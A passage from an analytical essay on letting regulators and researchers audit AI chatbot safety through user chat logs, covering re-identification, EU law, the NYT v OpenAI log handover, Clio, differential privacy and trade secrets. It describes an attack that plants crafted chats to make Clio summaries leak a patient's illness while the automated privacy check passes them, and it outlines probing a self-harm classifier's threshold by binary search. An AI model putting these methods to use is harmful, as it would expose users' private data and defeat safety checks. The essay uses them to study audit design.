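| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Mask names and other entities | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Mask, then paraphrase | 1.50% | 45.9% |
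| Delete the phrases that a trained model marks as revealing | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| Replace identifying facts with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

The masking in the second row is closest to what publishers of chat datasets usually do. With this masking, at least one attacker could still identify the subject in 85.3% of the interviews. The sample contained only people whom an attacker had already identified, so the result shows how little masking helps identifiable people. It can't be used to estimate how many people are identifiable.

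False facts worked best on average, although some attackers noticed the contradictions and dismissed them as transcription errors. False facts would also be the most dangerous method for a safety audit. If the provider changed "my brother is in rehab" to "my brother is in Spain", the auditor would lose a sign of strain and could not know it had been there.

Deleting revealing phrases is more honest, because the reader can see the gaps. Wen and Li trained a small model to find such phrases by showing it how earlier attacks had succeeded. The method is promising, but attackers still identified about a third of the people.

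Xin and colleagues replaced all of the original text with artificial patient notes. A model wrote these under differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect the result. This gave the strongest protection of the methods they tested, but another model answered the medical questions less well with the artificial notes than with no notes.

Any method a provider chooses also has to work against future attackers with better models. GPT-4.1 Mini, from April 2025, identified 42% of the 143 unedited interviews when it could search the web. GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, identified 95% at its highest reasoning setting. Part of the gap is because GPT-4.1 Mini is a small model, but a provider that released logs in 2025 on the strength of a test against it would now face a greater risk of re-identification and could not undo the release.

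### When EU law treats data as anonymous

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about an identified or identifiable person, but not to anonymous information. Under Recital 26, part of the regulation's introductory text, whether a person is identifiable depends on all the means that the holder or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify them, given the cost, time and technology available.

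Under this test, a log can stop being anonymous as identifying people becomes faster and less expensive, even if its text stays the same. Tracing a scientist from an interview might once have taken an expert several days, and a court could have considered it unlikely that anyone would try. If an attack takes four minutes and costs less than a bus fare, a court would find it harder to reach that conclusion.

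The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, considered in *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025) who must be able to identify a person for data to count as personal. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank. It passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names, and kept the key linking the codes to the names. Several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

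The Court held that an opinion is information about the person who expresses it. It also held that coded data are not automatically personal data for everyone who receives them. If Deloitte had no reasonable means of finding out who wrote a comment, the comment might not be personal data for Deloitte, even though it was for the SRB. But the SRB's duty to inform commenters about the recipients of their data arose when it collected the comments. As Constantin explains, the Court judged that duty from the SRB's point of view, so it did not depend on whether Deloitte could identify the commenters.

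Suppose Tern's provider sends coded chats to the university team in Lisbon and keeps the key. The chats remain personal data for the provider. The team could argue that they are anonymous in its hands, but the argument is weaker than it would be for comments about a bank, because the teacher's message contains enough clues to identify her without the key. The provider should also have told users, when it collected their chats, that researchers might receive them.

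In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a similar rule to the GDPR's definition of personal data. Under its "Digital Omnibus" proposal, information would not be personal data for an organisation that had no reasonable means of identifying the person, even if a later recipient could identify them. The change needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. In February 2026 the EU's data protection authorities urged them to reject it, arguing that it went further than the Court had. The change might matter less for chat logs than it seems, because anyone who can read the text and use a search engine may well have reasonable means of identifying the person.

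If chat logs fail the anonymity test, the GDPR applies, but an audit can still be legal. The provider and the auditor need a legal basis, a limited purpose and proper security. Vetted researchers under the Digital Services Act, for instance, can receive personal data. A provider that refuses access because its logs "can't be anonymised" is leaving out that personal data can be shared lawfully under these conditions.

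### The New York Times v OpenAI

The largest known handover of chatbot conversations to outsiders came from a copyright case. The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023, and a federal court in New York is now hearing its claim alongside those of other news organisations and authors. The news organisations wanted the conversations to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles.

In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all of ChatGPT's outputs, including those in chats that users had deleted or would delete. OpenAI asked Judge Sidney Stein to reverse the order, and he refused in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), Stein considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had been infringing copyright. Other users presumably deleted chats that embarrassed them, and OpenAI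 had to keep those too. OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended that September.

The two sides also argued about how many chats the news organisations could have. OpenAI held tens of billions in compressed form and had to decompress them before it could search them. The news organisations first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion and later asked the court for 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million, which the news organisations accepted.

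The main disagreement came in October 2025, over whether OpenAI had to hand over the whole sample. OpenAI offered instead to search the sample for keywords and for strings of words that matched the plaintiffs' articles, and to produce only the chats it found. The news organisations' expert had estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of chats would be relevant in this way, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. For the rest, OpenAI would provide classifier results, such as how many chats concerned the news, but not the text.

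Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million logs after de-identifying them, and Stein affirmed the decision on 5 January 2026. Two months later, OpenAI had to hand over another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026) described these logs as "recently discovered" and reported that the two sides would discuss privacy safeguards in a confidential conference.

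### How the court weighed privacy

According to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), Wang accepted that users' privacy concerns were sincere but found three safeguards sufficient. The sample was a tiny part of what OpenAI held, OpenAI would de-identify it, and a protective order limited who could see it and what they could do with it. The newspapers pointed out that their lawyers and experts had been bound by the order's confidentiality rules for two years, and said they had given OpenAI "zero cause for concern", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*.

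OpenAI argued that the court had misunderstood what de-identification did. OpenAI's process removed names, contact details and numeric identifiers, but was not designed to remove medical details, finances or trade secrets that did not directly identify anyone. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) uses the word "anonymized" in its headline, but by OpenAI's description the logs were only de-identified. OpenAI had an interest in making its process sound weak because it did not want to hand over the logs, but the experiments on redacted text support its argument.

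OpenAI also relied on a 2010 appeal ruling, *SEC v Rajaratnam*, which overturned an order to disclose thousands of wiretapped calls that had not first been limited to relevant ones. Stein replied that the people on those calls had not known they were being recorded, whereas ChatGPT's users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily. That distinction is fair when applied to OpenAI's own storage of the chats. It is less persuasive when applied to the handover, because users did not volunteer to share their chats with a newspaper's lawyers.

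The court thought the whole sample was relevant because OpenAI argues that its use of the articles was fair, partly because people mostly use ChatGPT for other things. Chats unrelated to the news help show whether this is true. Stein also found no rule requiring a judge to choose the least intrusive method.

The National Law Review adds a practical reason to refuse offers like OpenAI's. If one side controls the search, the other cannot check whether the search missed anything or test a different theory. An auditor of Tern would face the same problem, because a search with the provider's classifier would miss the teacher's message.

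### Why a safety audit is different

The case shows that a court can compel access to huge numbers of chat logs, but it is a poor model for an audit. The news organisations were looking for their own articles, so users' private lives were incidental to the search. An auditor checking how Tern responds to suicidal users has to find and closely read the most private conversations in the log. De-identification that a judge considers adequate for a copyright case may not be enough for such an audit.

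An audit, however, can use far fewer chats. The 60,000 random conversations that Tern's auditor would need are 0.3% of the 20 million that the court first ordered OpenAI to produce. The auditor can also choose its question first and then request only the fields needed to answer it, whereas in the copyright case OpenAI's defence made almost everything relevant.

A judge, unlike an auditor, can also punish a lawyer who leaks evidence and settle disputes about what the other side must produce. A safety audit needs a law or a contract to provide these powers, and California's SB 1119 does not say whether the auditor may see chats. Court evidence may also stay sealed, so the public might learn nothing about ChatGPT from more than 100 million logs, whereas an audit is of little use if nobody can learn its findings.

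### Bulk access and the people who already read chats

*Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025), an article on the technology policy site Techdirt, objects to bulk access because nobody notified the users or gave them a say. The article refers to 20 million users, but the order covered 20 million conversations, and some people probably wrote several. OpenAI said that a protective order controls only what happens after the lawyers have the chats, and compared the demand to making Google hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages.

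Someone who tells a chatbot about an abortion or a debt may not want a stranger to read it, even if the stranger cannot work out who wrote it. Perfect de-identification would not remove this objection, which applies to auditors and researchers as much as to lawyers.

One reply is that strangers already read some chats. In September 2026, 404 Media reported that OpenAI was paying hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies, under the codename Project Lily. The contractors do not see usernames, and Privacy Filter processes the text first. But they can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes includes past uses of the chatbot and where the user may live. Such a summary gathers the kind of details that would identify the teacher.

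OpenAI did not answer when 404 Media asked where the company had told users about this, but pointed to a help page after the article was published. Anthropic also has people review chats from users who have switched on a setting that allows it, and says it removes account identifiers first. Google's Gemini carries a notice that people review some saved chats.

Project Lily makes it harder for a provider to claim that audits would be an intolerable intrusion. A provider that lets hundreds of contractors read de-identified chats to improve its product cannot easily object to a few auditors reading them under stricter rules to check whether the product is safe. Project Lily does not justify giving chats to anyone else, though, since users may object to the contractors too. Auditors should not copy the arrangement. They could work without the memory summaries unless a question required them,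 and the provider could tell users about the audit before collecting their chats.

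## How can logs be studied without being handed over?

A provider can let researchers analyse chat logs on a computer system they cannot copy from, or it can run the analysis itself and pass on only the results. Both approaches avoid the main danger of releasing logs, that copies stay in circulation while the tools for identifying people improve. But the less a researcher sees, the harder it is to find a rare failure, such as when Tern missed the teacher's warning.

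| Method | What the researcher sees | Would it reveal that Tern missed the teacher's warning? |
|---|---|---|
| Secure processing environment | The conversations, on a screen | Yes, if the researcher reads hers |
| The provider runs the researcher's program | The program's results | Only if the program recognises the warning |
| Automated summaries | Descriptions of groups of similar conversations | Only if Tern missed many similar warnings |
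| Differential privacy | Counts or summaries with random noise | Only as part of a total |

### Secure processing environments

Statistical offices have long used secure environments to let researchers work on tax and health records. If the Lisbon team won permission to study whether Tern misses more warnings in Portuguese than in English, the work would go roughly like this:

1. The team's application lists the fields and months it needs, and the regulator approves them.
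2. The provider copies only those fields into the environment, removes names and replaces each account with a code.
3. Team members log in under their own names. They cannot download files, paste text into another program or reach the internet, and the system records what they do.
4. They run their analysis inside. Any language model that sorts the conversations has to run there too, because sending chats to an outside service would be copying them.
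5. When the team wants to take out a result, a checker looks for anything that could expose a person, and then releases the result or asks for changes.

The last step takes more skill than it seems. Suppose one table counts 46 Portuguese conversations with warnings, and another, which leaves out the Azores, counts 45. Each table looks harmless on its own, but subtracting one from the other shows that exactly one of those conversations came from the Azores, a small group of islands.

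Researchers working in a secure environment can answer almost any question about what the logs contain. The team could read the conversations that scored just below 0.80, decide for itself which ones were warnings, and correct its classifier's mistakes. Cutting off internet access also blocks the strongest re-identification attacks, which relied on web search.

However, the environment does not stop the team from reading the teacher's words or remembering them. It also matters who runs the environment, because a provider that hosts it can watch what the team searches for and work out where the audit is heading.

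### Sending the analysis to the data

Researchers can write the questions and the provider can run them on its logs. Anthropic (2026) tried this with groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR, and believes these were the first public, independent studies of an AI company's own usage data.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes the procedure. Each group of researchers wrote questions for Claude to answer about every conversation, such as whether the assistant pushed back on the user. The groups first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations and check the answers. After a legal and privacy review, Anthropic ran the questions on about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026 for each group. The researchers received tallies and short descriptions of sets of conversations, but not the conversations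 themselves.

Anthropic's staff read every description first and redacted or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of them, including some that explained how users had got around Claude's safeguards. They also withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because they suspected its wording had produced misleading results. The agreements let Anthropic review the studies for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but gave it no say over the conclusions.

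The wording problem is serious. Some questions that had worked on WildChat produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations, and Anthropic admits that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the text. If the Lisbon team sent Tern's provider a program that counts warnings and checks whether a crisis line followed, the program might also fail to recognise "everyone would manage fine without me". It would then leave the teacher out of the count without the team knowing. The team would do better to run the program on all the logs and read a few hundred conversations in a secure environment to measure its errors.

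### Checking that the provider ran it honestly

A provider that runs the analysis itself could use a different program from the one the auditor specified, leave out conversations that make it look bad, or change the results. The auditor needs a separate check for each of these.

The auditor can check the program fairly easily by rerunning it on a random sample inside a secure environment and comparing the results with the provider's. This works only if the program gives the same answer every time. Anthropic's summaries would not meet this requirement, because two runs on the same data produce different groups.

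Some chips can also sign a statement of which program they ran, a technique called remote attestation. This would reveal whether a provider had swapped the program, but not whether it had given the right program an incomplete log.

To make later tampering detectable, the provider can publish a hash of each day's logs before it knows what regulators or researchers will ask. A hash is a short string calculated from the data, and changing even one word in the logs would produce a different string. But if the provider removed awkward conversations before calculating the hash, the hash would still match the incomplete log.

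The auditor therefore needs some conversations from another source. Users can supply them by downloading their own chats and sharing copies. The auditor then asks the provider to show that each of these chats is in the dataset. If the provider had dropped 5% of conversations at random, the chance that all 60 of 60 donated chats would still be in the dataset would be 0.95^60, or about 5%.

A dishonest provider would be more selective. If it removed only the conversations in which Tern missed a warning, about 1 in 20,000, then 60 ordinary chats would almost certainly all still be present. To detect this, some of the donors have to be people who had that kind of conversation.

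Anthropic describes no check of this sort in its pilot. It commissioned an outside audit, but the auditors looked for privacy leaks, not missing conversations. The three groups had to trust that their results came from a fair sample. The sample probably was fair, since Anthropic had little reason to cheat in a study of how people collaborate with Claude, but it would have more reason to cheat in a safety audit that could lead to a fine.

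### How Clio summarises conversations

The tool behind the pilot is Clio, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, explain how it works:

1. **Extracting features.** A small model reads each conversation and answers questions about it, such as what the user wanted. Clio calls the answers "facets". The model has instructions to leave out private details, so the teacher's chat might become "The user talks about feeling isolated after a move."
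2. **Clustering.** Clio turns these sentences into embeddings and groups those with similar meanings.
3. **Minimum sizes.** It discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. **Describing.** A larger model reads a sample of the sentences in each group and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details.
5. **Privacy check.** Another model scores each summary from 1 (identifies a person) to 5 (identifies nobody), and Clio removes those that score below 3.
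6. **Arranging.** Clio sorts the groups into broader categories that an analyst can browse.

It is cheap. Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of processing 100,000 conversations at about $49.

In a test on 19,476 invented chats in 15 languages, Clio put 94% in the right one of 20 categories. Random guessing would have got 5% right. Clio correctly categorised 84% of invented chats about harmful subjects. The lower score may be partly due to poor test material, because the model that wrote the chats tended to avoid writing realistic harmful ones. Separately, human reviewers judged 96% of 200 summaries of real conversations to be accurate.

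A model checked 5,000 real conversations for private information at three stages. It found some in about 10% of the raw conversations, in 1.5% after the first summary, and in none of the final group descriptions. The model had been right on 98% of 1,237 test examples, but those examples did not include attempts to trick it.

### What Clio can tell an auditor

Clio is good at finding problems nobody thought to look for. Anthropic compared its safety classifiers with a second model's judgement of how worrying each group of conversations was. The classifiers had flagged only 31% of the conversations in a group about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes, and had wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs. An auditor could look for the same kind of gap in Tern, such as a group of conversations about being a burden to others that the self-harm classifier rarely flagged.

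The minimum group size can hide rarer failures. In a sample of 250,000 Tern conversations, about 125 would contain signs of suicidal thinking, and Tern would miss about 12 of them. If the minimum were 50 conversations, those 12 could never appear as a separate group, though the full 125 might. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially for future outside studies, which will protect users better but also hide more failures.

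Anthropic avoids this limit in its own safety work. When its staff use Clio to look for misuse, they switch off the minimum sizes and the privacy check, and a small authorised team can trace results to individual accounts. There are good reasons to give outside researchers less access, but the version of the tool they get is poorly suited to the rare cases that Anthropic's safety staff can pursue.

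Clio's descriptions are also a poor guide to how common a problem is. In its guidance to the three research groups, Anthropic warned that if Clio is asked what Claude did wrong, it will find something wrong with every conversation, and that group titles tend to reflect the worst cases. It advised using fixed categories to count things and the free-text groups only to understand them. The published accuracy figures also don't cover judgements about the model's behaviour or the user's emotional state, which an audit of Tern would need to make.

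### An attack on Clio

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested whether an attacker could make a published summary of chats reveal a patient's illness. They built their own copy of Clio and gave it 1,000 WildChat conversations, plus an invented medical chat as the target. The attacker knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, and could plant specially written chats among the others.

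When the copy ran on Claude models, the best version of the attack found the illness in 39% of cases, compared with 22% for an informed guess. When it ran on Qwen, a Chinese model family that Clio's instructions were not written for, the attacker could name the illness with near certainty in 65% of cases. The attack became much weaker as the number of chats grew. With 100,000 chats and Claude models, an attacker who knew five symptoms succeeded for only 2% of targets, though every answer the attack gave was right.

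Across the four model families tested, 163 summaries gave away the illness. Most worryingly, the model checking for privacy flagged none of them and gave more than half the top score.

Anthropic replied that the attack would be very hard to carry out on the real system. It publishes the dates of a sample only after a study, so an attacker would have to plant chats without knowing when or what to target, and those chats would have to be picked in a random sample from an enormous volume. A team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's results and failed, although it linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project.

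Annamalai and colleagues answer that the researchers who design a study know its details in advance, and their acquaintances might too. Anthropic's argument is fairly convincing for a one-off study of a random sample.

Someone could more easily plan an attack around a compulsory audit with fixed dates, and the audit's designers should not rely on the automated check to catch the attack.

### Differential privacy

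Clio's protections depend on models following instructions. Differential privacy depends on arithmetic. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition. Let *x* be Tern's log for March, and let *x′* be the same log without the teacher's conversation. A procedure *M*, which turns a log into a published result, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of logs and every set of possible results *E*:

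Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*x′*) ∈ *E*] + δ

The same must hold with *x* and *x′* swapped. This means no result may be much more likely with her conversation in the log than without it, or the reverse, so nobody can learn much about her from the result. Epsilon (ε) sets the limit. At ε = 0.5, a result can be at most e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely. At ε = 5, the limit is about 148 times, which protects her much less.

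Delta (δ) allows for a small chance that the limit fails. It has to be tiny, because a procedure that published each conversation in full with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would satisfy the definition with δ = 0.00001 and still expose about ten conversations in every million.

Suppose the auditor wants to know how many warnings Tern missed in March. The true count is 515 out of 2,300. The provider adds a random number, positive or negative, from a Laplace distribution, in which small numbers are the most likely. The scale of this noise is the most that one record can change the count, divided by ε. One conversation can change the count by 1, so at ε = 0.5 the scale is 2. About 95% of the time, the noise is within three times the scale, or between −6 and 6. The provider might publish 512 or 519, and the auditor would still conclude that Tern missed about 22% of the warnings.

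Published failure rates are less accurate for small groups. If 46 of the warnings were in Portuguese and Tern missed 10 of them, the published count would probably fall between 4 and 16, giving a failure rate between 9% and 35%.

This version protects one conversation. Removing someone who had 30 conversations with Tern in March could change the count by 30. Hiding the whole person therefore takes 30 times as much noise:

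| What the guarantee protects | Most it can change the count | Noise, 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation | 1 | Up to 6 |
| One user, counting at most 3 conversations each | 3 | Up to 18 |
| One user, counting up to 30 conversations each | 30 | Up to 180 |

With noise of up to 180, the 515 missed warnings could appear as anything from 335 to 695, and the Portuguese figure would be meaningless. The middle row is a common compromise, but it discards most of the conversations of the heaviest users, who may be in the most trouble. The provider could also count users instead of conversations. Each person would then change the total by only 1, but the auditor would learn how many people Tern had failed at least once, not how often.

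Each further question also weakens the protection. The epsilons of separate results add up, so 20 overlapping counts at ε = 0.5 come to ε = 10, and the limit rises from 1.65 to about 22,000. An auditor may therefore have no privacy budget left to follow up a surprising result. A dishonest provider could also take a few cases off the count and blame the noise.

### What Urania lost in quality

Urania, a system from Google, applies differential privacy to summaries like Clio's. It adds noise when it groups conversations and when it counts the size of each group. A model then chooses up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list of about 200, and Urania adds noise to each group's keyword counts. Another model writes the group's description using only the most frequent keywords, so a private detail that is not on the list cannot reach the summary.

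Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified copy of Clio on conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and measured how many of the copy's topics Urania also found. The total ε here is the sum of the values they used at each stage.

| Privacy setting | Total ε | Share of topics found |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | No limit | 91% |
| Very low | 17 | 72% |
| Low | 14 | 46% |
| Medium | 8 | 27% |
| High | 5 | 8% |

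The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the weakest setting to 300 at the strongest. AI judges still preferred Urania's summaries 62% to 70% of the time, perhaps because they were broader and tidier. The examples suggest that the judges overrated these summaries. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the Clio copy filed the conversation under Russian language support, while Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology".

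Urania resisted attack better than Clio. Annamalai and colleagues tried their attack on Urania at ε = 25, which is very weak protection, and the attacker's confident answers were right 15% to 51% of the time, compared with 100% against Clio.

Google has since used Urania on real conversations with a far stricter privacy limit. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) studied 2.1 million Gemini conversations about making and editing images, with a total ε of at most 0.04. They could describe common habits, such as how often people asked to change a background, but they dropped groups of fewer than 50 conversations.

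That works because the habits are common. If Tern's provider used an ε of 0.04 for a single count with the simple method above, the noise would be up to 75. The auditor could still see that Tern missed roughly a fifth to a quarter of all warnings, but could learn nothing about the ten warnings in Portuguese. Google's guarantee also covers single conversations, and Liu and colleagues leave the protection of whole users as an open problem. *SHIP* (2026), which compares five differentially private methods, shows that researchers are still looking for better ones.

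### Synthetic logs

A provider could instead give researchers synthetic logs, which are invented conversations that resemble the real ones. These are useful for preparing an analysis. The Lisbon team, for example, could write and debug its program on them before its time in the secure environment began.

Synthetic logs are much less useful as evidence. A model that imitates Tern's logs reproduces what is common in them, so a failure that occurs once in 20,000 conversations may be missing or appear at the wrong rate. Models also avoid writing some of the material an audit needs, as Anthropic found when it generated harmful chats to test Clio. Synthetic text can even be worse than none, as Xin and colleagues found with artificial patient notes.

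Even real conversations from another service can mislead. Tamkin and colleagues found that WildChat contained many requests to write prompts for an image generator, which were not typical of Claude's use. An auditor who tuned a program on stand-in data would have to test it again on Tern's own logs.

### Data donation

Users can donate their chat histories directly to researchers, without going through the provider. In a careful study, software on the donor's own computer first removes names or picks out the relevant conversations. The donor then looks through what is left, deletes anything too private and uploads the rest. Researchers get the real text and can ask the donor what happened after the conversations.

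The great strength of this method is consent, but only the donor gives it. If the teacher shares her chats, she also reveals that her brother is in rehab, which he has not agreed to.

The differences between donors and other users can also distort a result badly. Suppose 0.15% of Tern's users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week. If only 2% of them donate their chats, compared with 10% of other users, the rate among donors will be 0.03%, a fifth of the true figure. Researchers can correct for age or country if the provider publishes figures for all its users, but they cannot correct for distress that nobody has measured. Studies that recruit people who say a chatbot harmed them have the opposite bias. People who have died cannot donate their chats, although their families sometimes can.

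Donated conversations are therefore a poor measure of how often Tern fails, but they are good for studying how a failure unfolds and for detecting when a provider leaves conversations out of its own figures.

### Logs that no longer exist

All of these methods work only if someone has kept the conversations. If Tern's provider deleted chats after 30 days, an auditor who came every two years would find records for about 4% of that period.

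The chats that companies retain are also unrepresentative. Field reports in *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts* that Anthropic extended its retention period to five years only for users who do not opt out of training. Some of its business customers have agreements that it will retain nothing. Many chatbots also offer temporary chats, which people may well choose for the subjects that embarrass or frighten them most. If they do, old logs will contain too few of the conversations that a safety audit most needs.

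Cross-Border Data Forum's *New Study* reports that Christakis studied five large chatbot services and found that most maintain internal data pipelines that persist after a user deletes a message. In the second part of the study, *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis (2026) adds that a government's request to preserve data can override both the delete button and the settings for temporary chats. Users may therefore lose the protection of deletion even if no auditor gains access to their data.

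### Chats the provider cannot read

On 13 May 2026 Meta announced Incognito Chat, which lets people talk to its AI on WhatsApp without Meta being able to see the conversation, according to Reuters' *Meta to launch 'Incognito Chat' for private AI conversations on WhatsApp* (2026). The AI processes messages inside sealed hardware that Meta says it cannot look into. Quartz (2026) reported that Meta does not store the conversation and that closing the app or locking the phone ends the session. Meta can still see that someone opened an incognito chat.

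Christakis calls this the first mass-market case of confidentiality enforced by design rather than by promise. A provider that cannot read a chat cannot easily pass it to the police, lose it to hackers or produce it in court. It also cannot step in when a user is in danger. If the teacher had written to Tern in this mode, the model could still have shown her a crisis line, but no human reviewer could have seen her message and there would be no log of what Tern did.

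An auditor could still send test messages and read the guardrail specification. Outsiders would also need to check that the hardware runs the software Meta says it does, and in August TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) still listed open questions about verification. These checks would not show how often the chatbot fails in conversations with real users.

In principle, a provider could run a classifier inside the sealed system. It would check each conversation for warnings before the text was deleted, and report only a total, with noise added for differential privacy. But nobody could read a sample of the conversations to find out what the classifier had missed, and some users would feel that a chat checked by a classifier was not what they had been promised.

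### Deleting or keeping

Deleting chats protects users, because every stored chat is exposed to hackers, police requests and lawsuits for as long as it exists. The copyright case against OpenAI showed that users' chats can end up in a dispute that has nothing to do with them. But people often discover a failure months later, and if the provider has deleted the evidence by then, no one can show whether its safeguard worked.

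One compromise is to delete the text but keep a few facts about each conversation, such as the model version, the self-harm score and whether a crisis line appeared. This would protect the teacher's privacy fairly well, but it would keep her score of 0.62 and delete the sentence that shows the score was wrong.

Another option is to keep a small random sample of full conversations for auditors and delete the rest. Suppose Tern has 240 million conversations in the two years between audits. An auditor would need 60,000 of them, or 1 in 4,000, for a good chance of seeing one missed warning. Measuring the failure rate reasonably well would take a million, or 1 in 240. At that rate, a user who talked to Tern every night for two years would have about three conversations in the sample.

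Keeping a sample is far less intrusive than keeping everything. But the sample would have to include temporary chats, or it would miss the people who use them. If it included them, the provider could no longer promise that those chats disappear. A court could also order the provider to hand over the archive, unless the law that created the archive reserved it for audits.

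## How far does commercial secrecy justify withholding records?

A provider has good reason to keep parts of its fine-tuning records and guardrail specifications from competitors and from people trying to get round its safeguards, but much less reason to keep them from a regulator or auditor who must keep them confidential. Companies often call both kinds of withholding "protecting trade secrets", but the term has a narrower meaning in law.

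### What makes a record a trade secret

Under the EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive, a trade secret must have commercial value because it is secret, its holder must have taken reasonable steps to protect it, and people who normally deal with that kind of information must not generally know it or be able to get it easily. According to Sokhansanj's *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (2026), US law applies much the same test.

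A company can share a trade secret with people who are obliged to keep it confidential. Tern's provider can show its fine-tuning records to engineers, lawyers and suppliers without losing protection, because they have all agreed not to disclose them. In *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto*, a 1984 decision about pesticide data, the US Supreme Court said that an owner loses the right by telling people who have no obligation to protect the secret. A regulator with a legal duty of confidence has that obligation, so a provider can give it the records and keep its trade secret.

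The EU directive also leaves in place any law that requires companies to disclose trade secrets to public authorities. In the EU, then, calling a record a trade secret affects how a regulator must handle it more than whether the regulator may have it.

### Which parts of Tern's files would a competitor want?

Neither definition covers information that is merely embarrassing. Applied line by line to Tern's invented records, the test gives mixed results:

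| Record | Value to a competitor |
|---|---|
| The 6,000 dialogues with answers by clinicians | High, because they were expensive to produce |
| "Raised the weight on user satisfaction from 0.2 to 0.3" | Some, though the weight was chosen to suit Tern's other signals |
| "Long-chat safety score fell two points" | A little, as a warning of what to avoid |
| "Product lead approved" | None |
| The self-harm threshold of 0.80 | Almost none, because it applies only to scores from Tern's own classifier |
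| "Show the local crisis line" | None, since users can see it happen |
| The full collection of chat logs | High, as training data |
| The teacher's conversation alone | Almost none, though it is very private |

The provider's best argument for withholding the third row is that failed experiments have commercial value. A competitor could avoid paying for the same training run, but only if it knew what change had damaged safety in long chats. If the provider hid the weights and the description of the data, a reader would still learn that a safety score had fallen and that a manager had approved the model anyway, which is what a safety auditor most needs to know.

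Training data is harder to divide up in this way. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a summary of the data used to train and fine-tune their models. Elon Musk's xAI says this would reveal trade secrets such as the sources and sizes of its datasets and how it cleans them, according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026). Sokhansanj points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have already posted their summaries, and that OpenAI's is particularly general. If California accepts summaries like these, xAI will struggle to show that the law forces it to give away anything valuable. However, a provider could reasonably object to publishing a detailed record of a training run.

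### Competition, security and lawsuits

Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that companies are suing competitors and former employees over trade secrets because, in lawyers' view, other forms of intellectual property give AI technology relatively little protection. xAI brought one such case against OpenAI, but a judge dismissed it in June 2026 because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from former xAI staff, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*.

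These disputes are about people who move between companies. They are a reason to require a cooling-off period for an auditor who might later join a competitor, but they give little reason to withhold records from a regulator, which doesn't compete with the companies it oversees.

Security is a separate concern, because a detail with no commercial value can still help an attacker. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) warn that people who understand specific safeguards can target them. They consider model weights even more sensitive, because someone who stole a copy could cause catastrophic harm.

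It is less certain how much a particular detail would help an attacker. Anyone able to estimate scores well enough to exploit Tern's threshold could find it without a leak, by starting with a message that scores about 0.5 and halving the remaining range with each new message. Seven messages would locate it to within 0.01, unless the provider noticed and closed the account. A leak of the classifier itself would be much worse, because an attacker could then test messages in private until one passed.

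Fear of lawsuits is harder to document because companies seldom give it as their reason. The Foundation Model Transparency Index suggests it as an explanation for why companies publish so little about risks. It is also an obvious concern now that the Raine family has used OpenAI's own self-harm flags in their complaint. But a record of a manager ignoring a warning is not a trade secret just because it could hurt the company in front of a jury.

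A better argument for withholding records is that staff may stop writing down their doubts if they expect every one to appear in a lawsuit. With that fear, OpenAI's testers might have kept their unease about the sycophantic GPT-4o update to themselves before its release, and no auditor would have found it. This effect is difficult to measure because unwritten doubts leave no record.

Banking law addresses part of the problem by limiting how people can use a document rather than who can see it. Since 2006, an American bank that gives its supervisor a legally privileged document has still been able to assert the privilege against everyone else. A similar rule for AI regulators would remove one reason for companies to withhold records from them, without denying people who sue anything they could have obtained before.

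| Reason for withholding | Against a regulator | Against an accredited researcher | Against the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Weak | Moderate, if the researcher might work for a competitor | Strong for data and methods |
| Security | Supports secure storage, not refusal | Supports a secure environment, and sometimes hiding exact settings | Strong for safeguards still in use |
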